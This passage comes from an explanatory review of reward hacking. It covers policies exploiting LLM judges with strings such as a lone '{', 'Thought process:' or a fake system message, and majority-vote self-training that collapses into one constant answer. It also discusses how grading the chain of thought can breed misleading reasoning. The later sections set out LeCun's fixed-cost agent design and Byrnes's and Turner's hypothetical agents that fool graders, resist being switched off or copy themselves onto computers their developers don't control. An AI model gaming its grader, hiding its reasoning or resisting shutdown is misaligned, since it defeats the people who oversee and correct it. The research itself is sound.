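False-positive rates alone still helped predict whether a pattern would be exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time. With exposure, the figure rose to 97.4%. Exposure helps most in predicting which of several dangerous flaws will be exploited first.

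In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find in real data. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure would conflict with one of the simpler measures. The table shows two of these six runs, both with the same judge.

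| Run | Pattern | Policy's starting rate | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that an advanced method gave the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| 1 | Assertion that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 2 | Assertion that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| 2 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs. The judge's false-positive rates alone would have wrongly predicted the assertion about theorems in run 1, where the policy exploited the fake system message first. In run 2 the policy exploited the assertion first, although its starting rates would have predicted the fake system message.

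Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, doubling the exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation began. The researchers' formula puts the start at around step 43 for an exposure of 6.1 and around step 82 for an exposure of 3.3. In the six later runs, exploitation began after 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps.

Blocking a known flaw doesn't delay exploitation much. In two runs, the researchers programmed the reward to reject the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure also predicts little about what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern later became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

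### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All exploitation occurred on problems that the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on problems it had solved five to seven times, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's group comparison may explain this, because it gives an accepted response a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in the group. On hard problems, an empty response may be the only one accepted. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

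Whether training makes a pattern more common also depends on the judge's average acceptance rate. Suppose the judge accepts responses with a certain pattern 60% of the time. On the hard problems, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all responses early in training, so this pattern would do much better than average and become more common. On the easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, because most of the honest answers were right, so the same pattern would do slightly worse than average and become rarer.

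The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. If difficulty does explain most of it, developers face an awkward choice, because a policy has the most left to learn from hard problems.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Two of the judges were a small reasoning model and a version of it that researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary responses, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%. But in the runs on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three and the original model in only one of three.

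The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, and the original on 13%. For "Thought process:" the rates were 61% and 37%. Both judges trained the same three starting policies, so the differences in exposure came entirely from these rates. The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because the policy's ordinary responses included almost no examples of either pattern.

An accurate judge can also resist exploitation. Another judge, xVerify, was 98.5% accurate, accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and was never exploited. Newer models also differ widely. Of two released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other strings, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5%. A developer therefore has to test each judge on strings like these.

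### How far the prediction carries over

The prediction has been tested only on one small policy, one kind of mathematics and patterns that researchers already knew about. A larger policy could exploit a pattern that nobody has thought to measure, and exposure can't be calculated for such a pattern. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three versions of the policy, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs would be.

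Planting the patterns also limits what the experiment can show. None of the three control runs led to exploitation, so the experiment shows what happens once a policy produces these patterns fairly often, but not how it would come to do so. Planting isn't necessary for a collapse, since Zhao and colleagues saw one in a policy that nobody had taught to answer "Thought Process:". But they don't report how often their policy gave that response at the start, so their run can't be used to check the prediction.

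### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and developers must decide whether evaluators should see it. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final reply, while its safety reward model also read the reasoning. OpenAI aims not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write misleading reasoning, which would make it harder to detect misbehaviour by reading it. However, according to Redwood Research's review of the post, automated graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models.

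## Models that reward themselves by majority vote

A judge that compares responses with a reference answer needs a source for that reference. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the model being trained as the source. They asked it the same question many times and treated its most common answer as correct. The model is then both learner and evaluator, and it gets no outside information about which answers are right.

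Each training step in their experiments starts with 16 questions. The model writes 32 responses to each one, a program extracts and counts the final answers, and each response y gets the reward

r(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

The model trains on these rewards, and the updated version then answers and votes on the next batch. The vote requires no extra computation, because this kind of training already generates many responses to each question.

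A majority vote can be right even when most of the individual answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The most common answer among 32 samples is then correct more than 95% of the time. But if the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer only 30%, the vote usually goes to the wrong answer, and training makes that mistake more frequent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a given question, training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

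Shafayat and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it separately on three sets of problems and measured its accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With each training set, the self-trained model's best average accuracy was about twice the original model's. With two of the training sets, it essentially matched the best result of a model trained with true answers.

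The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. With majority-vote rewards, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers, and then fell sharply. Training on true answers kept improving the model over the same period.

### The same answer to every question

The model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly rose, as did its KL divergence from the original model, while its accuracy on the test problems fell. After 1,200 steps it was answering every question with 1 and a few random words or symbols. Its whole response to a question about perfect squares below 2023 was "espionage", a dash and the number 1 in a box.

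A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward. If 20 of 32 responses agree, the average reward is 0.625, and if all 32 agree, it is 1. A model that solved every problem correctly would also get 1 every time, so both models get the same reward. On hard problems, the constant answer is probably much easier to learn.

The majority vote also can't correct the model once all its responses to a question agree. Every response then gets a reward of 1, which equals the group's average, so its advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty still pulls the model towards its original behaviour, and its weight in these experiments was just 0.001.

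Qwen3-14B-Base, which has twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also collapsed on the DAPO problems. The smaller model collapsed on an easier set of 12,000 problems too, after more than two passes through it.

### Delaying the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their true answers to track accuracy during training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests, so a developer could use a small set to decide when to stop. But this requires some true answers, and majority voting was meant to work without them.

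Another remedy is to compute the original model's majority answer to each question once and keep those answers as fixed labels. A model that always answers 1 is then rewarded only on the questions whose stored label is 1. In the experiments, training was much more stable with fixed labels than with votes that changed during training, and the results were about as good.

The researchers also tried training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. They identified these without true answers, by choosing the questions on which the original model's answers agreed most often. The model did not collapse in three passes through this smaller set, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained with true answers on all the problems. The reward quickly reached about 0.9, so more agreement could add little to it. But the researchers say the model could still collapse in a longer run.

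Training on very few questions can prevent collapse for a similar reason. When the researchers trained the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without their answers, it soon gave a consistent answer to nearly every problem, so the votes produced almost no further updates. Accuracy stayed high, although the gain over a majority vote by the original model was small.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, on larger datasets, performance rose and then fell with every self-generated reward they tested. Small datasets prevented this collapse, even when the model initially preferred a wrong answer to every question. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model, not on engineering choices. They therefore suggest using the step at which a model collapses as a quick indicator of how much it could gain from reinforcement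 learning with true answers.

### Rewarding confidence

A model can also be its own evaluator without a vote. Self-certainty rewards it for being confident about each token it writes. For a response y of T tokens to a question x, the reward is

r(x, y) = (1/T) Σ KL( U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens, y_<t is the text before token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if the model has no preference between tokens and grows as its predictions become more certain. In a vocabulary of only two tokens, a 50–50 prediction would earn 0, a 90–10 prediction 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction 1.61. The method needs no final answers to compare, but it rewards confident mistakes just as much as confident correct answers.

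In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting and self-certainty as rewards for Qwen and Llama models, using problems in subjects including mathematics and science. Self-certainty eventually caused a collapse in every setting. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had received extra training on mathematical text.

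Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Later in that run, it answered 0 to questions about the mass of sugar in a solution and the maximum speed of a wheel. Its reasoning had reached the right result in both cases, but every response ended in 0, so they all matched the majority vote and received full reward.

The researchers then changed the training that came before the voting. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters had gained nothing from majority voting. The base version did gain from it after fine-tuning on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, and gained more if it had also trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the solutions without the reasoning didn't produce these gains. This supports He and colleagues' conclusion that success depends heavily on the starting model.

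In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model judges its own answers in words. This method can be used for a letter or a piece of advice, whereas a majority vote needs short answers that a program can match. It relies on the model recognising a good answer rather than on its answers agreeing. He and colleagues left such methods out of their analysis, so their finding that performance rises and then falls may not apply to them.

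### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority voting works better at first than one would expect given its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of these mistakes by replacing some true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is what a mistaken vote would produce. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers replaced as with none. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced, while Llama models got worse at 50%.

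Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches instead of single questions. Each question contributes a vector to the update, pointing in the direction its rewards would move the model's parameters. These vectors are added together into one change to the parameters, which all questions share. In the models they measured, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

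A wrong vote therefore has little effect even on its own question. In the first training batch of the main experiment, the vote was wrong on 76 of the questions analysed. By a linear estimate, the batch update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these, because the other questions in the batch moved the model in a useful direction.

To separate useful movement from error, Wilson and colleagues write the update from voting as

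G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E,

where G_true is the update that true answers would give for the same responses, and E is at right angles to it. β is the share of the useful step that voting loses, which works much like a lower learning rate. E moves the model in a different direction. Its relative size is R = ‖E‖ / ‖G_true‖.

Suppose the batch has B questions and the vote is wrong on a fraction ε of them. Let s_e be the typical size of the sideways error from one wrong vote, and s_g the typical size of a question's contribution under true answers. Finally, let ρ_e and ρ_g be the average alignment between two such errors and between two such contributions, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 identical ones. Then

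R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · ( 1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e ) / ( 1 + (B − 1)ρ_g ).

If the errors point in unrelated directions, ρ_e is 0 and they partly cancel. Their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the useful contributions share a direction and eventually grow in proportion to it. R therefore shrinks towards zero in large batches, however often the vote is wrong. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the useful part, and R settles at

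ε · (s_e / s_g) · √( ρ_e / ρ_g ).

No batch size can remove this bias. The table gives R for invented values, assuming the vote is wrong on 30% of questions, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors aligned as much as the useful part (0.02) | Errors four times as aligned (0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
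| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base before training were close to the first case. Contributions under true answers had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The voting errors had an alignment of at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward.

### A cosine of nearly 1

Wilson and colleagues also compared the directions of the two updates directly, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions. Even two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different questions. Depending on the model, their cosine was between 0.37 and 0.84. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the cosine between the voting and true-answer updates by the geometric mean of each method's agreement with itself. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives

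0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) = 0.997.

The corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 on five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1, and every result was consistent with a true value of 1. On average, voting moved these models in the same direction as true answers would have. Some error remains in an actual batch. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the uncorrected cosine between the two updates was 0.93 at the start and 0.97 after 20 steps of training on votes.

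To test whether the pattern of errors matters, the researchers reversed some of the true rewards on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they picked the responses at random. In the other they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-answer update.

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By length |
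|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random reversals shrink the expected update without changing its direction. If each reward r is reversed with probability ε, its average becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant ε, so when 30% of rewards are reversed, the expected update is 0.4 times its original size. Reversals that depend on response length favour short responses on every question, and at a rate of about 30% they turn the update slightly away from the direction that correct rewards would give.

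When errors share a direction, their rate also matters, although Wilson and colleagues conclude that only the shared direction does. The length-based errors were about equally aligned at all three error rates, but their effect grew steeply with the rate. The error rate, ε, also appears in the formula for the remaining bias.

An off-the-shelf reward model with about 3 billion parameters, tested on the same responses, had a corrected cosine of 0.982 (95% confidence interval 0.974 to 0.991), compared with 0.997 for majority voting. A cosine of 0.982 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, which is small, but adding questions can't eliminate it. The reward model gives higher scores to certain kinds of response whatever the question, so its errors add up across a batch instead of cancelling out. Rewarding the answer with the highest total self-certainty gave a similar cosine, 0.975. These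 comparisons come from one small model before any training, so they don't show how much worse a fully trained policy would be.

### Good updates and a later collapse

The favourable result applies to one update at a time. Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of many updates by training Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once on votes and once on true answers, with the same 256 questions at each step. After 20 steps, they tested both versions on 500 other mathematics problems. Training on votes had raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on true answers. But the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with true answers.

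Most of the benefit of training on votes therefore came from giving already popular answers more consistently, as He and colleagues' account predicts, but some came from correcting wrong majority answers. Among the hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these (20%) had a correct one after training. Chance variation in the samples would change about 7%. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on others.

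The two runs can end in different places because each update changes the model that produces the next votes. In the run rewarded by votes, the gap between the reward and actual accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the other run it stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10. The errors at different steps were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. Over the nine steps measured, this made the total error grow a little faster than it would if the errors were unrelated. If errors of equal size kept that alignment for 500 steps, which nobody has measured, their sum would be about four times as large as without it.

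The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw could occur because voting errors stop being specific to single questions. Early in training, the model makes different mistakes on different problems, and a larger batch helps cancel them. Once the model starts to favour one answer everywhere, wrong votes reward the same habit on every question, and a larger batch no longer cancels the errors. The small batches in those experiments may have made this more likely. They held 16 questions, while the useful signal began to dominate at roughly 40 to 70 questions in the models that Wilson and colleagues measured.

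This explanation fits both sets of results but is still a conjecture. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted only 26 steps, and they did not analyse the sharp increase in the randomness of the model's output after step 15.

Their measurements also suggest that fixed labels may slow learning. After 20 steps, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as new votes, with a correct majority on 33% of questions compared with 35%. Yet an update based on the old labels produced only 63% of the useful movement, compared with 98% for new votes. Shafayat and colleagues, however, got similar final results with fixed labels on a different model.

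Wilson and colleagues expect true answers to help most with errors that recur across many questions, such as widely held misconceptions. They trained only on mathematics problems, where the model's mistakes mostly differed from one question to the next.

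## LeCun's proposed architecture with a fixed cost and a trainable critic

When a model is trained on a vote among its own answers, every update also changes the evaluator, and training can end up rewarding the answer 1 to every question. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022), a computer scientist then at Meta, proposed a design in which one part of the evaluator never changes. The agent learns how the world works mainly by observing it, and chooses actions by predicting their results. LeCun calls the work a position paper, says almost all of its ideas have appeared elsewhere, and expects a working system to take many years.

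Most of the agent's knowledge would come from prediction. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) estimates that a model predicting hidden parts of its input gets millions of bits of information from each sample, while reinforcement learning provides a few bits for some samples. The agent's preferences would come from a separate cost module with two parts. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that scores how bad a situation is, so lower scores are better, unlike with rewards. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

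### One decision

In an invented example, a household robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen while a person is standing in the doorway. The configurator module prepares the other modules for this task. The perception module turns the camera image into a list of numbers, s[0], that represents the situation. The actor then proposes three moves that would take the robot straight through the doorway. The world model predicts the state after each move, and in the second predicted state the robot hits the person.

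The cost module scores these predictions before the robot moves. The intrinsic cost adds 0.1 for the energy used in each of the three moves and 5 for the force of the collision, and the critic predicts 0.2 for the rest of the trip, for a total of 5.5. Every module is differentiable, so the computer can calculate how a small change to each move would change the total. The actor uses these gradients to revise the plan until it has the robot wait for the person to step aside. Energy still adds 0.3, and the critic predicts 0.4 for the longer trip that remains, so the total falls to 0.7. The robot makes only the first move of this plan, then observes the result and plans again. Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control.

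A short-term memory stores the states and their intrinsic costs, which later become training data for the critic. In the simplest version, the critic's prediction TC for the state at time τ moves towards the intrinsic cost IC a fixed time δ later, by minimising

( IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ) )².

The stored states can come from the robot's observations or the world model's predictions, so errors in the world model can also cause errors in the critic. Planning is slow, so LeCun would also train a policy to produce the planned actions directly. If a plan exploited an error in the cost module, the policy could learn to repeat its actions.

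LeCun writes the cost of a state as C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), and the cost of a plan generally as the sum of C over its predicted states. Taken literally, this formula counts some costs several times. Suppose plan A has a single cost of 6 at the third step, and plan B has a single cost of 9 at the first. A critic that accurately forecasts the total cost to come would predict 6 after each of A's first two steps, so A would score 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 and B would score 9. The planner would choose B, the worse plan, for the same reason that giving the learner value as reward misled it in Marklund and colleagues' example. Counting the critic's forecast only at the last predicted state, as in the example of the cup, avoids the error.

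### Why the cost is fixed

LeCun says neither learning nor outside modification must be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If training could adjust the cost, the easiest way to lower it might be to change how it is calculated instead of changing anything in the world.

For a robot, LeCun would include costs for excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery. Other terms would encourage curiosity and social behaviour, so that the agent would find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He would rather specify such objectives than program behaviour directly, because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change.

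However, the formula leaves a way around the fixed part. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum,

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s),

and the configurator sets the weights u₁ to u_k. If it set the weight on human pain to zero, that term would stop affecting decisions even though nobody had changed it. LeCun recognises the risk. He warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, including any safety guardrails among them, and suggests putting the flexibility in the critic. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals.

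### The same division in the brain

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the human brain in similar terms in his series *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*. In his account, a large Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts without useful knowledge and learns throughout life. A small, mostly innate Steering Subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies drives such as hunger and pain and sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem. LeCun's world model, actor and critic correspond roughly to the Learning Subsystem, and his intrinsic cost to the Steering Subsystem.

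If the comparison holds, a fixed cost doesn't determine what the agent will pursue. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug they have never tried because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward system would score the drug highly, but their learned values outweigh that. Some people with alcoholism even change the innate signal to match their learned values by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This ability is good for the person, but it would be a problem for an engineer who wrote the innate signal and expected it to govern behaviour.

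### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the design might lead to capable agents and that some intrinsic cost might make them kind. He argues that nobody knows how to write such a cost, and that LeCun's brief suggestions would probably fail.

His argument begins with the costs unrelated to kindness. A robot designed to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to charge it. Pain, curiosity and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also create reasons to gain control, so removing the hunger and pain costs wouldn't solve the problem. The agent would need social drives strong enough to outweigh these reasons.

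No simple instrument can measure whether nearby people are happy in the way a gauge measures battery charge, so Byrnes assumes that an engineer would have to train a classifier. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a human nearby is feeling joy or is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The engineer would then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper doesn't specify this procedure; it is Byrnes's best guess at what LeCun might mean.

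The agent now depends on both the classifier and the critic to generalise. The classifier has to score situations unlike any in the labelled video, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has carried out. If the classifier gives a low cost to something terrible, an accurate critic will steer the agent towards it. If the classifier is right but the critic mispredicts the cost of a new kind of plan, the agent can carry out the plan before the intrinsic cost registers the mistake.

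Byrnes then argues that planning makes these failures more likely, because the planner looks for whatever scores best. In his example, an agent finds that films of happy people trigger the classifier, so it starts making its own. While adjusting the editing settings, it finds that certain textures produce extremely good scores, and it plays the result on a loop. The film contains nothing that people value, and the agent would have a reason to stop anyone from turning it off. The planner can exploit the critic in a similar way. It searches a huge number of possible plans, including ones that use new technology, and will favour any that the critic wrongly rates as excellent.

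Because the design is differentiable, the actor could search efficiently for inputs that mislead the cost. Researchers often construct images that fool a classifier by following the gradient of its output with respect to the image. LeCun's actor similarly follows the gradient of the cost with respect to its actions, through the world model. It can reach only states that the world model predicts are achievable, which rules out many misleading inputs but not an edited film.

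Simpler systems have failed in both ways, including Ibarz and colleagues' frozen Atari reward models and Fujimoto and colleagues' critics trained on fixed data. An agent that keeps acting would correct many of its critic's errors, but Byrnes is concerned about plans for which a correction comes too late, such as the agent copying itself to computers that its developers don't control.

His more extreme predictions have much less support. He imagines an agent that keeps people strapped to beds on heroin because they thank it constantly, but he says this behaviour doesn't immediately follow from the scores. Nobody has built the agent he describes, so the size of the risk depends on how well future classifiers and critics generalise.

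One precaution is to penalise plans that differ too much from past experience, as conservative Q-learning and KL penalties do. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the simplest versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing original research, which is much of the reason for building it.

### Guardrails and an altruism controller

LeCun argues that an objective-driven agent can be made safe because it compares possible actions with its objectives every time it plans. A chatbot trained with RLHF instead relies on behavior learned during training. Slides by LeCun (2023) divide the agent's objectives into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable terms meant to ensure safety. LeCun (2024) describes the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

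Whether this would work depends on how the guardrails enter the calculation. Suppose hitting a person adds 10 to a plan's guardrail cost but cuts its task cost by 12. If the planner minimises the sum, as in the 2022 formula, it will choose that plan. A hard limit would rule the plan out whatever the benefit. Crest Africa quotes LeCun as saying that systems should pursue the objectives people give them "subject to guardrails", which sounds more like a limit than a term in a sum.

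Even a hard limit needs a way to detect violations. A force sensor can enforce a maximum grip strength without any learned model, so LeCun's reply is convincing in that case. But his examples of guardrails in the same report include not running people over, empathy, and submission to humans. The agent would need a trained model to recognise a person and a far more sophisticated one to recognise a lack of empathy, so Byrnes's two generalisation problems remain for these guardrails.

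In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov (2023) proposed adding an Altruism Controller to the architecture. It would record how much social and self-interested costs usually contribute to plans in each context. For example, saving power might normally dominate the planning of an arm movement, while the happiness of the people nearby should dominate the plan for a day. If self-interest played an unusually large part in the plan for a day, or if the situation were entirely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure the actor.

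This could catch a robot that neglects people to protect its battery. It would be less useful against the film, because the classifier counts the film as a social benefit, so the plan would look strongly altruistic. Only the check for new situations might stop it.

Leventov would also add critic components that judge whether a plan reflects human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines. He admits that people disagree about these standards, and he isn't sure that a network could learn them from examples. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write, even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov grants that the Altruism Controller could fail. He also grants that an agent able to tamper with itself could change every module, including the supposedly immutable cost, and he considers that problem unsolved.

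Others see the trainable critic as the better place to intervene. *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests using a brain-like critic for alignment, with weights that people could easily train or even edit by hand. Byrnes similarly allows that if researchers could read a trained critic well enough, they could check the agent's goals directly, and the intrinsic cost wouldn't have to be perfect.

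### A fixed cost that reads a changing model

A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post pointed out that the intrinsic cost receives the agent's internal representation of the world instead of raw video. LeCun's paper confirms this. Byrnes answered that the classifier might then generalise better, but that labelling would be harder because people would have to label numbers that reflect how the agent interprets a scene. For example, someone may be physically comfortable but distressed, and the right label could depend on which of these the agent is representing.

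LeCun also asked how the cost function could stay fixed while the representation it takes as input keeps changing. Suppose the seventh number in the state represents the force on a person's body, the eighth represents the brightness of the room, and the cost increases with the seventh. If further training swaps the two numbers throughout the perception module and the world model, predictions stay as accurate as before, so the prediction error doesn't reveal the problem. But the unchanged cost function now penalizes brightness and ignores force. Real training would change what the numbers represent more gradually, but it could have the same result.

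An engineer could freeze the representation, but then the agent couldn't form new concepts in it. If the cost were retrained as the representation changed, it would no longer be immutable. A cost computed only from physical sensor readings wouldn't depend on the representation, but it couldn't include kindness.

Leventov answered that immutability is a matter of degree. The intrinsic cost could change slowly and under careful governance, and the higher levels of the world model could also learn slowly enough for the other modules and human understanding to keep up. He suggested these levels might have to stay much the same over any five-year period. This would reduce the mismatch, but the agent could hardly revise its most general ideas between versions.

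### A reward function that users can correct

Unlike LeCun, Silver and Sutton (2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*) let the reward function keep learning. They expect future agents to gain superhuman abilities mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable signals such as profit, exam results or energy consumption.

A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. The agent could learn from many automatic measurements, while a small amount of human feedback corrected which ones it used. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that an agent told to make paperclips would change course once its actions began to distress people. He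 adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research.

Such a reward could correct errors that LeCun's design would make permanent. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent raises its step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. The user could complain, and the network could then give less weight to steps.

Byrnes answers that the correction works only while the user can notice the problem and do something about it. An agent could also raise its reward by pressuring the user into giving good feedback, or by forcing the user to exercise. He argues that even if the network can combine 100 signals in any proportion, choosing cleverly between combinations doesn't help if every combination rewards some dangerous behaviour. He claims that every combination would be dangerous in a sufficiently capable agent, but gives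 examples rather than a proof.

Feedback might train the critic to rate manipulative plans badly while the agent is still too weak to coerce anyone, because early attempts at manipulation would fail and earn low rewards. For this to work, the low ratings would have to generalize to much more effective plans later on. Byrnes expects the usual cycle of training, testing and repair to keep producing better products until an agent can plan around the repairs, for instance by hiding what it is trying to do.

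Byrnes qualifies this prediction for present chatbots. He thinks a language model picks up much of its behaviour from human writing, so its apparent kindness is some evidence of real kindness. An agent that learned mainly from rewards would lack that source of human habits. Rewarding only short-term results could reduce the agent's incentive to seize control, but Byrnes thinks this would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

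### What V-JEPA 2 uses as its cost

Meta built part of LeCun's design in V-JEPA 2, a video model released in 2025. A version of it can control a robot arm. An engineer gives the system a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome resembles it. The cost of a sequence of actions a is

| Pred(s, a) − Enc(goal picture) |,

the distance between the predicted representation and that of the goal picture. The planner samples many action sequences, concentrates the next round of sampling on the best ones, and carries out the first action before planning again.

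This planner has no trainable critic and no intrinsic cost for pain, curiosity or kindness. The distance formula is fixed, and the engineers froze the perception network before training the part that predicts the effects of actions, so the representations that the formula compares couldn't change meaning during that training. The system can still make mistakes if two scenes differ in an important way but have similar representations. A person sets its goal each time, and its tasks are short movements such as reaching for an object or picking it up, so its results provide little evidence about whether a classifier for kindness would stay accurate when a powerful planner optimizes against it.

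LeCun has since left Meta's research group and, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is executive chairman of the company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

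## The dispute over agents that aim at a grader's score

LeCun's agent would carry out whichever plan its cost module scores best. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that nobody should build a capable agent that aims at a score in this way, however carefully they design the grader. Unlike Turner's argument, Byrnes's later objection to LeCun's design depends on how well its classifiers and critics generalise.

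### An actor that wants high scores

Turner developed the argument partly with Garrett Baker. It has five premises:

1. An actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, for example by predicting how many diamonds each plan would produce.
2. The actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score.
3. The number of possible plans is vast, because it multiplies with every step. With 10 options at each of 30 steps, there are 10^30 plans.
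4. No grader that people can build is right about all of these plans, and some bad plans score higher than any good one.
5. A capable enough actor can find those plans.

If all five hold, the actor will choose a plan that fools the grader. The actor isn't malfunctioning, because its designers gave it the aim of getting a high score.

The claim that some bad plans score highest needs the most support. A grader can make many mistakes without ranking a bad plan first, since scores that are too low or only slightly too high may never change which plan wins. Turner argues that searching many plans inflates the highest score, an effect that also inflated critics' estimates in Q-learning. With standard normal errors, the highest score among a million equally good plans is too high by about 4.86 on average, compared with 1.54 among ten. Errors like these only make the chosen plan worse than its score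 suggests. Turner's conclusion requires some errors much larger than the differences between good plans, and he expects any large space of real-world plans to include plans with such errors.

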